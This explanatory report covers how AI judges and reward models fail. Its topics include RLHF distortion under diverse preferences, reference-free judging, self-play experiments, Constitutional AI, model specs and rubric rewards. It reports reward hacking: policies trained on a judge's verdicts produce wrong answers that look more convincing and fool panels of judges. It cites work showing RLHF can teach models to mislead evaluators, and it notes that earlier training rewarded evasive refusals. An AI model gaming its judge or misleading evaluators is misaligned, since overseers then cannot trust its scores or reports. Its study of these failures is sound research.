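For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues found that distortion grows at least linearly and at most quadratically with β if the policy is unconstrained. In practice, developers keep the policy close to a reference policy, a frozen copy of the model made before RLHF. Under that constraint, distortion can grow exponentially with β.

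Their construction has three answers, a, b and c, and sets β = 10. Two users in 10,000 value b at 1 and the other answers at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Nearly all the comparisons in the training data involve c, which appears 50,000 times as often as a or b. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because the minority strongly prefers it. The judge therefore scores b above a. Suppose the reference policy almost never produces c and splits its output between a and b. The constraint prevents the policy from moving much towards c, so training moves it to b. Yet the mean value of a is about 0.1, roughly 500 times b's mean of 0.0002.

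*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) is a reply that qualifies the earlier result without overturning it. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply also assumes Bradley-Terry users and measures success by mean value, but it analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme a score can be, and tracks the mismatch between the answers in the preference data and those the reference policy produces. Let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequencies in these two sources. In a representative range of constraint strengths, the distortion grows roughly as β times B. With no mismatch, it grows in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

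The mismatch in the example with a, b and c is enormous: the reference policy produces answer a 50% of the time, but a makes up only about 1 in 50,000 of the sampled answers. Gölz and colleagues noted that their proof relied on such a difference and left the matched case open. A large mismatch is dangerous according to both papers, and the reply shows that the exponential loss disappears without one. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences. The paper's theorems support this conclusion if mismatches in practice are modest, which can only be established by examining datasets. A developer who trains on comparisons of another model's answers cannot be sure of a match, and a second judge can face the same problem if the first judge labelled answers from an older policy.

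Even the best possible rate allows a substantial loss, including the Pell Grant outcome at β = 10. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, has the lowest possible distortion. Instead of using a single score, it looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate against any rival policy. In the Pell Grant example it would also choose other content, because other content wins most comparisons. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) adds that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the whole population but not subgroups, so low-income students could do much worse than the bound suggests while the average user does well.

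### Recording the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a judge that outputs a range of values for each answer instead of one number. In one version of this method, distributional preference learning, the judge gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method uses ordinary comparison data and needs no information about the raters. It has to infer the spread from patterns across many pairs, because a single pair is not enough. An 80:20 split fixes only the ratio of the gap to the spread, at about 0.84, so a small gap with little disagreement fits as well as a large gap with a lot.

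On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the method detected that something was missing. In the version with a mean and a standard deviation, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in value on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but 53% on the two combined. The researchers then scored each response by a pessimistic estimate, the value at the bottom 1% of its range. With a second version of the method, which divides the range into fixed categories, this scoring cut the preference for harmful responses to 13.4%, from 25.1% for the standard judge. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two percentage points below the standard judge.

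The improvement came from the pessimism. Without it, the same judge preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard judge did. Pessimism is useful when one group of raters considers a response dangerous and the developer wants to respect that objection. It would probably not help low-income students. When most raters do not want a piece of information but a few need it badly, the values they place on it also vary widely, so its pessimistic score would be low.

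A judge can also be built to match the share of people who prefer each answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a small set of weighted reward functions, fitted so that together they reproduce the observed split on every pair of answers. For the college chatbot, one function with weight 0.8 could score other content higher, and another with weight 0.2 could score grant information higher. The system could then offer both answers or let the student choose between them. Fitting the set requires a reliable estimate of the split on each pair, which takes either several raters per pair or enough similar pairs. Labels that record only the majority's choice cannot provide that estimate. The fitted set shows that a second opinion exists and how common it is, but the shares alone do not identify who holds it.

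Several comparisons from the same rater carry more information than the same number from different raters. With only one comparison per person, a population where everyone is indifferent looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues review work showing that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater in a population, given certain assumptions about how values depend on an answer's features. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows why these assumptions matter by constructing, for any fixed number of repeats of the same comparison, two populations that produce the same data but have opposite rankings by mean value. Response times are another possible source of information, since a rater who answers immediately may feel more strongly than one who hesitates.

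### Judges for individual raters

The most direct remedy is to keep a record of who made each label. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper, tests a minimal version on PRISM, a public dataset with stable rater identities in which people from 75 countries scored model responses from 0 to 100. Raj first trained an ordinary reward model on the pooled preferences. He then fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 raters to convert the model's score r into that person's score:

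predicted score = α · r + β

Here α adjusts for how much of the scale a person uses, and β (unrelated to the decisiveness of users above) adjusts for whether they tend to score everything high or low. With only a few ratings per person, a line fitted separately to each would fit chance variation, so the method pulls every line towards the population's average line, and pulls harder when a person's own data are less reliable.

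The typical error on ratings held back for testing fell from 25.52 points to 23.33, a drop of 8.58%. Fitting separate lines without the pull gave an error of 23.73. An error of 23 points on a 100-point scale is still large. Part of the gain comes from learning how generously each person rates in general, since that part remains even when the reward model's scores are shuffled. Results on other data were mixed. When the reward model scored coherence, the method increased the error for two of three models in the Llama family.

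A straight line with a positive slope never changes the order of two answers, so accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34%. For the college chatbot, this kind of correction could account for some students giving lower scores than others, but it would still leave other content ranked above grant information for all of them. The method also needs at least three scores from each person, and on PRISM Raj used only raters with six or more. Demographic information was a poor substitute for these scores. Of six characteristics Raj tested, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a statistically reliable relation to the fitted lines, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in β.

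To order responses differently for different people, a judge has to model what each person prefers. Reward models clearly have room to improve at this. Raj cites a 2026 benchmark of individual users' preferences by Ma and colleagues, on which the best frontier reward models reach 75.9%. But a better score on such a benchmark may not produce a better assistant, because Raj also cites a study in which a reward model's accuracy on pairs was only weakly related to how well the resulting policy served individual users.

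Few people will label enough answers to train a judge of their own. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a small number of common preference patterns from everyone's labels, then estimate each person's mix of patterns from a handful of choices. Training such a judge requires several labels per person, linked by an identifier, and using it requires some choices or other information from the person it serves. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that even minimal information about raters can help, and that full feedback from each type of user allows learning the best policy. It also proves that no method that trains a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, can both learn the best policy and use the data efficiently.

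A stack can undo this in one step. Suppose the first judge scores answers for a particular student, but the second judge receives the labels without the student's details. Income is then hidden context again, and the second judge learns a new average. To prevent this, every label passed down the stack has to include those details.

Knowing each person's preferences is also not enough to calculate the mean value. A person's error rate shows how large the gap in value between two options is relative to that person's own inconsistency. Someone who always answers decisively will seem to care more than someone who wavers, even if both care equally. Adding up values across people therefore requires a decision about how to compare one person's values with another's.

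### When an average is the right target

An average is right when the raters want the same thing and disagree only because they make mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by mean value if deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, given some mild conditions on the distribution's shape. Tired raters comparing translations of a sentence might come close to meeting these conditions. The students do not, because their opinions about grant information range over 10 points, while their opinions about other content range over 1.

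Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone, such as the wording of a public notice. The developer then has to choose which kind of average to use to combine people's values. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both have a mean of 2. Nash welfare, which multiplies the values, favours the first response, 4 to 3 for a population of two. Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers, which may be what a public body wants, though critics say it rewards blandness. With the mean, a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous, and they don't claim that mean value is always the better goal.

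A chatbot that talks to one student at a time rarely faces this constraint. It can ask about family income or add a sentence about the grant to an answer on another subject. Halpern and colleagues note the concern that such tailoring could narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. But an average has no benefit for the two shops with different refund terms, because the answer that wins the pooled vote will be wrong for one of them.

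## Judging whether an answer is correct without a reference answer

Many questions have an answer that does not depend on who is asking. An accountant and a student who ask how a lease affects a company's profit both want the right figure, so there is no disagreement for a judge to average. The judge still needs something to compare a response with, such as a reference answer (a correct answer that someone has written or checked) or the result of running a program. Researchers use the term "reference-free" for a judge that has neither.

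A judge without a reference answer can work out the answer itself and compare. It can also estimate from the response alone how likely it is to be right, using signs such as a familiar method or a figure of sensible size. These signs are often good evidence because correct answers usually have them, but wrong answers can have them too, so a judge that relies on them measures how plausible an answer looks. A judge may do this even when instructed to work out the answer itself.

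The early evidence for model judges did not show whether they were judging correctness or responding to appearance. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with human preferences between responses more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Those preferences are partly predictable from appearance. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes with predictors that used only the surface form of the responses.

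### Questions that the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested correctness separately from preference in *No Free Labels*. Financial analysts wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each question. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, with reference answers from GPT-4. They corrected 15 of the GPT-4 answers, which were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

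Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each response as correct, incorrect or not sure. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers could split each judge's verdicts by whether its own answer to the question was correct. They measured each judge's agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The table gives the results for four of the judges when they had to pick the correct response from a pair.

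| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
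| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it had answered incorrectly, and Phi 4 did no better than chance. A human reference recovered most of the loss. The judge's own answer helped on questions it could do but gave no clear help on the others, where GPT-4o's drop from 0.30 to 0.16 is within the margins of error. This fits the distinction between information and computation, because an expert's reference adds new information to the prompt, while the judge's own answer only reworks what the judge already has.

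A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human references on the questions it had failed, while GPT-4o reached only 0.30 without references on the questions it had failed. The two sets of questions differ, but Krumdick and colleagues report that the small model with references can also beat the large one without them on the same responses. They also tested the five reward models that scored highest on a public benchmark, and none matched even the weakest judge with a human reference.

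Whether the reference is correct matters more than whether a person wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached an agreement of 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own checked answers and 0.46 with no reference. When the researchers inserted an error into the human references, agreement fell to 0.21 because judges started to reject correct responses.

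The design probably makes the judges that had references look better than they are. The annotators were instructed to grade by the same reference answers, so some of their agreement with the judges comes from using the same text. The judges are also models from 2024. Newer models can answer more of these questions and would presumably judge more of them well, but the same difficulty would remain on harder questions.

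References help more on some tasks than on others. A survey, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), describes judges trained for six languages whose kappa was 0.69 to 0.75 with references and only slightly lower, 0.63 to 0.68, without them. For open-ended writing, *RAVEL* (2026) found that a high-quality reference contributed more to agreement with people than any other part of the judge's prompt, including the rubric. Without a reference, the judge ordered pairs of complete texts as people did only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

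### Training against an imperfect judge

A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in evaluation, because training moves the policy towards whatever the judge accepts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that optimising a learned reward degrades the true objective it stands for. Other researchers tried combining several reward models. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), this reduced the problem without removing it, partly because the reward models shared errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed a similar problem with human judges, where training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead the people who evaluate it.

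Liu and colleagues' controlled stack shows the same pattern at its second level. Policies trained against the smallest second judges, with 1.7 billion parameters, eventually earned very high scores from those judges, while gpt-oss-120b, the first judge, scored the same policies lower and lower. When the second judges reasoned before scoring, the policies reached a better peak and then declined less. Arithmetic problems allow a stricter test than another model's score, because a program can check the final number.

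### Self-play with a hidden check

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran such a test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The main experiment used self-play, meaning that the same model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, both wrote and judged the answers. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. As judge, it then saw each question and answer without a reference, scored the answer from 0 to 1, and accepted it if the score was at least 0.5. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the policy to make the accepted ones more probable, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

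Zhou also turned off the model's extended reasoning and required a short, structured answer. This kept accuracy to about 20%, which left many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

The hidden check compared each final number with the dataset's solution on 1,319 test questions. Its results were not given to the judge or the policy, or used in training. The judge accepted 72% of answers before self-play and 94% afterwards, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

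The difference between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy follows from its two kinds of error. A judge accepts all correct answers except those it wrongly rejects, plus the wrong answers that it lets through. Subtracting accuracy from that total gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the judge accepted 91% of wrong answers after self-play and rejected about 3.5% of correct ones. With accuracy at 0.20, the gap is 0.80 × 0.91 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72. The average over three runs was 0.74. The false-positive rate cannot exceed 1 and the second term can only reduce the gap, so

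gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

The gap can be at most 0.80 for a policy that is right 20% of the time, and at most 0.10 for one that is right 90% of the time. This bound follows from arithmetic, but experiments can show how close the gap comes to it. In the main experiment, it came very close. With extended reasoning and a related set of problems, initial accuracy was 84% and the gap reached 0.086 out of a possible 0.164. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model answered truthfully 89% of the time, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were true.

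Much of the headline gap existed before training. The untrained model's judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers, which put the gap at about 0.51, and self-play added roughly 0.23. To find out what had changed, Zhou gave the later answers to the original judge. On a sample of 128 questions, its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had become more convincing to the same judge. The wrong post-training answers it accepted were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors.

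A control experiment supports the claim that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. Zhou repeated the training with the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the true solution. The gap then moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. In this comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 points but left accuracy flat.

### Other judges accept the same answers

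The policy might have learned quirks of its own judge that another model would catch, so Zhou gave the policy's answers to judges that were not used in training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

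The panel's 55% was the lowest rate of three runs, which averaged 65%. Most of this comes from each judge's own leniency. If the three judges' errors were unrelated, they would still unanimously accept 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92 of the wrong answers, or about 47%. The rest reflects shared errors, which also appear in other settings. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three language-model judges repeated another judge's mistakes in 55.8% of verdicts, against 27.5% expected by chance.

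Zhou explains the panel's failure with a simple model in which every judge becomes more likely to accept a wrong answer as the answer looks more plausible. The panel then also becomes more likely to accept it under any voting rule where an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection, including majority vote and unanimity. Training can therefore get wrong answers accepted under all of these rules by making them look more plausible.

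That is roughly what happened when Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward. The share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For Qwen3 14B, which was not on the panel, the share rose from 56% to 85%. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* describes a related effect in the opposite direction, where the policy learns to refuse to answer when the judges it is trained on share a doubt, and using a panel of judges does not remove the effect.

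### Committing to an answer first

The Qwen3 4B judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on the sample of 128 questions, even when told to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if it was unsure.

Zhou then required the judge to write out its own final answer before making any comparison, and to pass the answer under review only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. The model was the same and could still see the answer under review, but its own final answer was now correct 97% of the time. In a third version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the answer under review. On the full test set, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

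The reason is that a judge whose own answer does not depend on the one under review can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The chance of making that particular mistake is no greater than the chance of making any mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

where the judge's accuracy is measured on the questions that the policy got wrong. Qwen3 4B solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason, which puts the ceiling at 7%. A rate of 71.9% is far above that, so under the plain instruction to solve the problem first, the answer on display must have influenced the verdict. Zhou calls this anchoring.

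Extra computation may also contribute. In a later experiment with Gemma as the policy, the judge that solved problems without seeing the answer could write up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) with reasoning switched on, while the judge that scored a displayed answer was limited to 256. Some of the improvement there could therefore come from having more room to work out the answer. The practical advice is the same under either explanation, but if the extra room helps, a judge given more of it might do better even without first committing to its own answer.

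The procedure also worked as a training reward. When Zhou trained the policy on verdicts from the judge that could not see the policy's answers, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The policy's accuracy barely changed, so the new reward prevented the inflation but did not make the policy better at arithmetic. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* similarly reports that training with a judge did not produce a policy better than a vote over the untrained model's own answers.

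Committing to an answer first helps a judge only if it can solve the problem. Zhou showed this with 120 recent programming problems, using hidden software tests to check which programs worked. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the judge chose the one it rated highest. Choosing from a larger pool optimises against the judge without any training. When Qwen3 1.7B was also the judge, increasing the pool from one program to 16 widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

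With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap at 16 programs was 0.38, and having the judge commit to its own solution first cut it to 0.23. For the 1.7B judge, committing first widened the gap from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found much the same when judges used their own answers as references. The remaining gap of 0.23 also suggests caution about tasks that are less tidy than arithmetic, because two correct programs can look quite different and the judge can be wrong about whether a program agrees with its own solution.

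The study has a single author, and its largest model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. The most dramatic figures come from grade-school problems with reasoning suppressed, where the answers are whole numbers that a program can match exactly. In the replication with a Gemma policy, only three of five runs showed the inflation. Zhou argues that the risk depends on how often the policy is wrong rather than on its size, which would make the result relevant to leading models on problems at the edge of their ability. The bound supports part of this argument, because it allows a large gap when the policy is often wrong. The experiments do not test whether a much stronger judge would accept so many wrong answers. Human labels can correct for a weak judge's errors in evaluation, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that using the judge reduces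 the labelling needed by at most half if it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

### When the question is what a person wanted

Unlike an arithmetic problem, the message from the customer with the opened headphones doesn't contain everything needed to answer it, because the right reply depends on the shop's terms. A judge could still commit to an answer before reading the reply that warmly promises a refund, for example by writing that shops usually give store credit for opened headphones. The reply's friendly tone would then have less influence on the verdict, but the verdict's accuracy would depend on whether the judge had guessed this shop's terms correctly.

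Suppose nine shops in ten give store credit and the tenth gives refunds. The judge never sees any shop's terms and always takes store credit as the right answer, so it is right 90% of the time. But the bound on its false-positive rate uses its accuracy on the cases the policy gets wrong, not its overall accuracy. A policy trained on these verdicts learns to offer store credit everywhere, so all its wrong replies go to customers of the tenth shop. The judge accepts all of these replies, so its false-positive rate is 100%. The gap between its pass rate and the policy's true accuracy is 0.10, the largest possible for a policy that is right 90% of the time.

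Zhou acknowledges that the result for training assumes the judge and the policy make largely independent errors. That is reasonable for sums, because a sum has many possible wrong answers and two models seldom give the same one. But a question about what someone wanted often has only a few likely answers. Two models that learned from similar text will probably choose the same one when the prompt does not settle it, and training on the judge's verdicts makes their answers more similar.

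Matching is also harder, because two good letters of condolence may not share a sentence. A judge that required a match with its own letter would reject most good ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* notes, citing earlier work, that such false negatives slow learning. A judge that only checks whether the letter seems as good as its own is again scoring how an answer looks. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests, but leaves this to future work.

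Even with a clear standard, a judge may not notice when an answer departs from it. Chen and colleagues had seven judges decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and tested whether small edits to the claims changed the verdicts. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit should not have mattered, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when it should have. They were better at noticing when an edit made a claim cover more cases than when it made the claim more certain. For the shop, changing "you may be able to get a refund" to "you will get a refund" makes the claim more certain. Customer service is very different from scientific claims, so the percentages may not apply, but a judge with this weakness could approve a promise that the shop will not keep.

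Having the judge commit before it reads the reply might be more useful for finding out what information is missing. The system could require the judge to state what the right answer depends on, here the shop's terms for opened goods, and whether it has that information. If it doesn't, the system could withhold the score and look up the terms or ask a member of staff. This would work only if the judge recognised that it didn't know the terms, instead of assuming the shop does what shops usually do.

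## Written rules as a source of intent

The sentence "Opened headphones qualify only for store credit" would settle the headphones case. If someone adds it to the judge's prompt for this shop, the prompts for the two shops differ, and the judge has information about what this shop wants. The judge can then score store credit higher even if no rater ever chose it. If the shop changes its terms, staff can edit the sentence instead of collecting new comparisons. But the writer has to know what the shop wants and think to state it, and the judge still has to apply the rule to each case.

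### Constitutional AI

Anthropic built a training method on written principles in 2022, partly to correct a fault that came from its labels. It had asked raters to choose the more harmless of two responses, and they often rewarded evasion. The model learned to meet sensitive questions with replies such as "I can't answer that". Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with 16 short principles. Their method works as follows:

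1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. When a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The model critiques its own answer under a randomly chosen principle. In the wifi case it notes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the critique. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
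4. Developers train a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
5. The new model writes two answers to each of 182,831 prompts. A feedback model sees each pair with one principle, such as to prefer what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. Its probabilities for the two options become the label.
6. Developers train a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They then use it to train the model from step 4 by reinforcement learning.

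The final model was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers rated it more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. The written rules seem to have supplied an aim that the labels lacked, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. The researchers had also told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, while the older labels came from raters without that instruction. New labels collected under that instruction might also have removed the evasiveness.

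Using more principles did not make the revisions score as more harmless. The model may already have had a working idea of harm that any one principle could prompt it to use, though many of the 16 principles were quite similar, which may also explain the result. Bai and colleagues write that the method distils "LM interpretations" of the principles into the reward model.

### Constitutions and specifications in current use

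In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, which explains the reasons for its principles. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude struggled to apply the earlier version's guidelines to new situations. The new text is more than 35,000 tokens long (Willison, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026) and keeps a few hard constraints, including a ban on helping with bioweapons.

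Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, calls the constitution a crucial part of training. Claude uses the constitution to write training data and rank possible responses, which can help train later versions of Claude. In this stack, one model's misreading of a passage can become a label used to train the next model.

OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule, but developers or users can override some lower-level defaults, and context alone can override a guideline. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) state in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* that OpenAI trains its models to comply with the spec. They name deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in 2024, as a method in which written principles directly shape the training signal. That method uses reasoning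 models as judges.

### Rubrics as rewards

A constitution covers every request, but developers can also have a rubric written for a single one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn such a rubric into a reward:

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and wⱼ is the weight of criterion j. The judge sets cⱼ to 1 if the response meets criterion j and to 0 otherwise.

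One of their medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give over four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric lists the lower dose as an essential criterion, so a judge that has learned only the formula can still mark down an answer with the higher dose.

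The rubric's weights could also let a dangerous answer earn more than a third of the reward, even though every criterion is sensible. The rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), an optional one (0.3) and a pitfall to avoid (0.9), which add up to 5.3. A response that dangerously recommends giving all 780 units at once could still earn 1.0 for the formula, 0.7 for using the patient's data and 0.3 for interpreting the severity, for a score of 2.0/5.3 = 0.38.

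Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's own rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
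| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Much of the gain did not need new information. When GPT-4o-mini, the judge, also wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the policy scored 32.7%. Spelling out the criteria apparently helped the judge use what it already knew. Reference answers added information from outside the judge. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which somewhat favours this method, but rubric training also gave a relative gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

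All the rubric scores in the table come from a variant without the formula. In this variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, so it weighs the criteria itself. This variant did best overall, which suggests a trade-off, since fixed weights are easier to inspect.

### Gaps, conflicts and vague words

The shop's sentence about opened headphones leaves a lot undecided. A customer may report that one earpiece never worked, and the sentence has no exception for faulty goods. Another rule may require the chatbot to keep customers satisfied, which is hard to do while refusing a refund. "Opened" might mean that the customer broke the inner seal or only tore the outer wrapping. The judge has to produce a score in all these cases, so it relies on its earlier training to fill the gaps.

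Zhang and colleagues looked for such problems in the Model Spec. They used language models to write more than 410,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other, and collected answers from twelve leading models. Three of the twelve, including one from OpenAI, then judged the five OpenAI models' answers against the full spec. A majority of the judges flagged all five answers for 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and for 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed with each other.

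Some of these requests had no fully compliant answer. If a user asks for risky information that also has legitimate research uses, helping breaks the safety rules, but refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions". Other requests exposed gaps in the spec. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer forms of protection. All the responses passed, so the judges had no basis in the spec for preferring the more useful refusals.

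The three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1% and the other two about 36% each. Their agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges. In one case, a chatbot explained how banks assess loans. Claude accepted the answer as educational, while o3 found that it broke the rule on regulated advice because it lacked a disclaimer. The researchers checked the disputes and attributed most of them to different readings of the spec rather than carelessness. They had designed the requests to be difficult, so agreement on ordinary requests may be higher.

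Ordinary conversations can divide judges too, at least when the rules are vague. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from an earlier Claude constitution and had five openly available models apply them to real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%.

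He and colleagues compare this with how courts interpret statutes. Laws can also be vague, but precedent, appeals and accepted principles of interpretation limit how far one judge's reading can stray. AI training mostly lacks such limits. To find each model's default reading, the researchers told it to read a rule broadly, then narrowly, and kept the cases where its verdicts differed. Without either instruction, all five models leaned towards the broad reading, but by different amounts and not for every rule. A developer who replaces one judge model with another may therefore change what a rule means in practice without changing its wording.

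Giving all the judges the same method of interpretation usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, and rewriting ambiguous rules also helped. But agreement does not show that the reading is correct. Five judges could all count tearing the wrapping as opening the headphones, even if the shop never meant that.

### One rule at a time or all at once

A judge may also interpret the same rule differently depending on what surrounds it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, tested six judges on 500 scenarios with a simplified Model Spec of 57 one-line rules.

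In one scenario, a parent asks for a plain yes or no on whether melatonin, a sleep aid, is safe for a 10-year-old, without a lecture about consulting doctors. The chatbot answers that melatonin is generally considered safe for short-term use, gives a dose and says it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice. When it was given all 57 rules, it classed the failure to suggest asking a paediatrician as a minor concern and found no violation.

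The researchers coded a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. Breaking any rule breaks the set, so a consistent judge should satisfy

verdict on the whole set = the highest verdict on any single rule

where the judge considers each single rule in a separate call. With two rules, the judges failed this test in roughly 10–30% of scenarios. With all 57, they failed in 40–80%. Part of the increase is arithmetic. If each rule had an independent 2% chance of a violation that the judge reports alone but excuses in the full set, two rules would produce at least one such case in 4% of scenarios, and 57 rules would do so in 68%.

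When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched, so the problem was not bad aggregation alone. The verdicts on individual rules had also changed. The change was significant for 65–79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and nearly always towards leniency. Root rules were affected too. Even when the researchers excused a judge for overlooking violations of lower-level rules, every judge was inconsistent in at least 20% of scenarios.

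They tried several remedies:

- Prompting. Making the judge go through every rule reduced inconsistency for three judges but increased it for Muse Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5.
- Authority levels. Adding the Model Spec's hierarchy to the prompt also helped three judges and made the same two worse.
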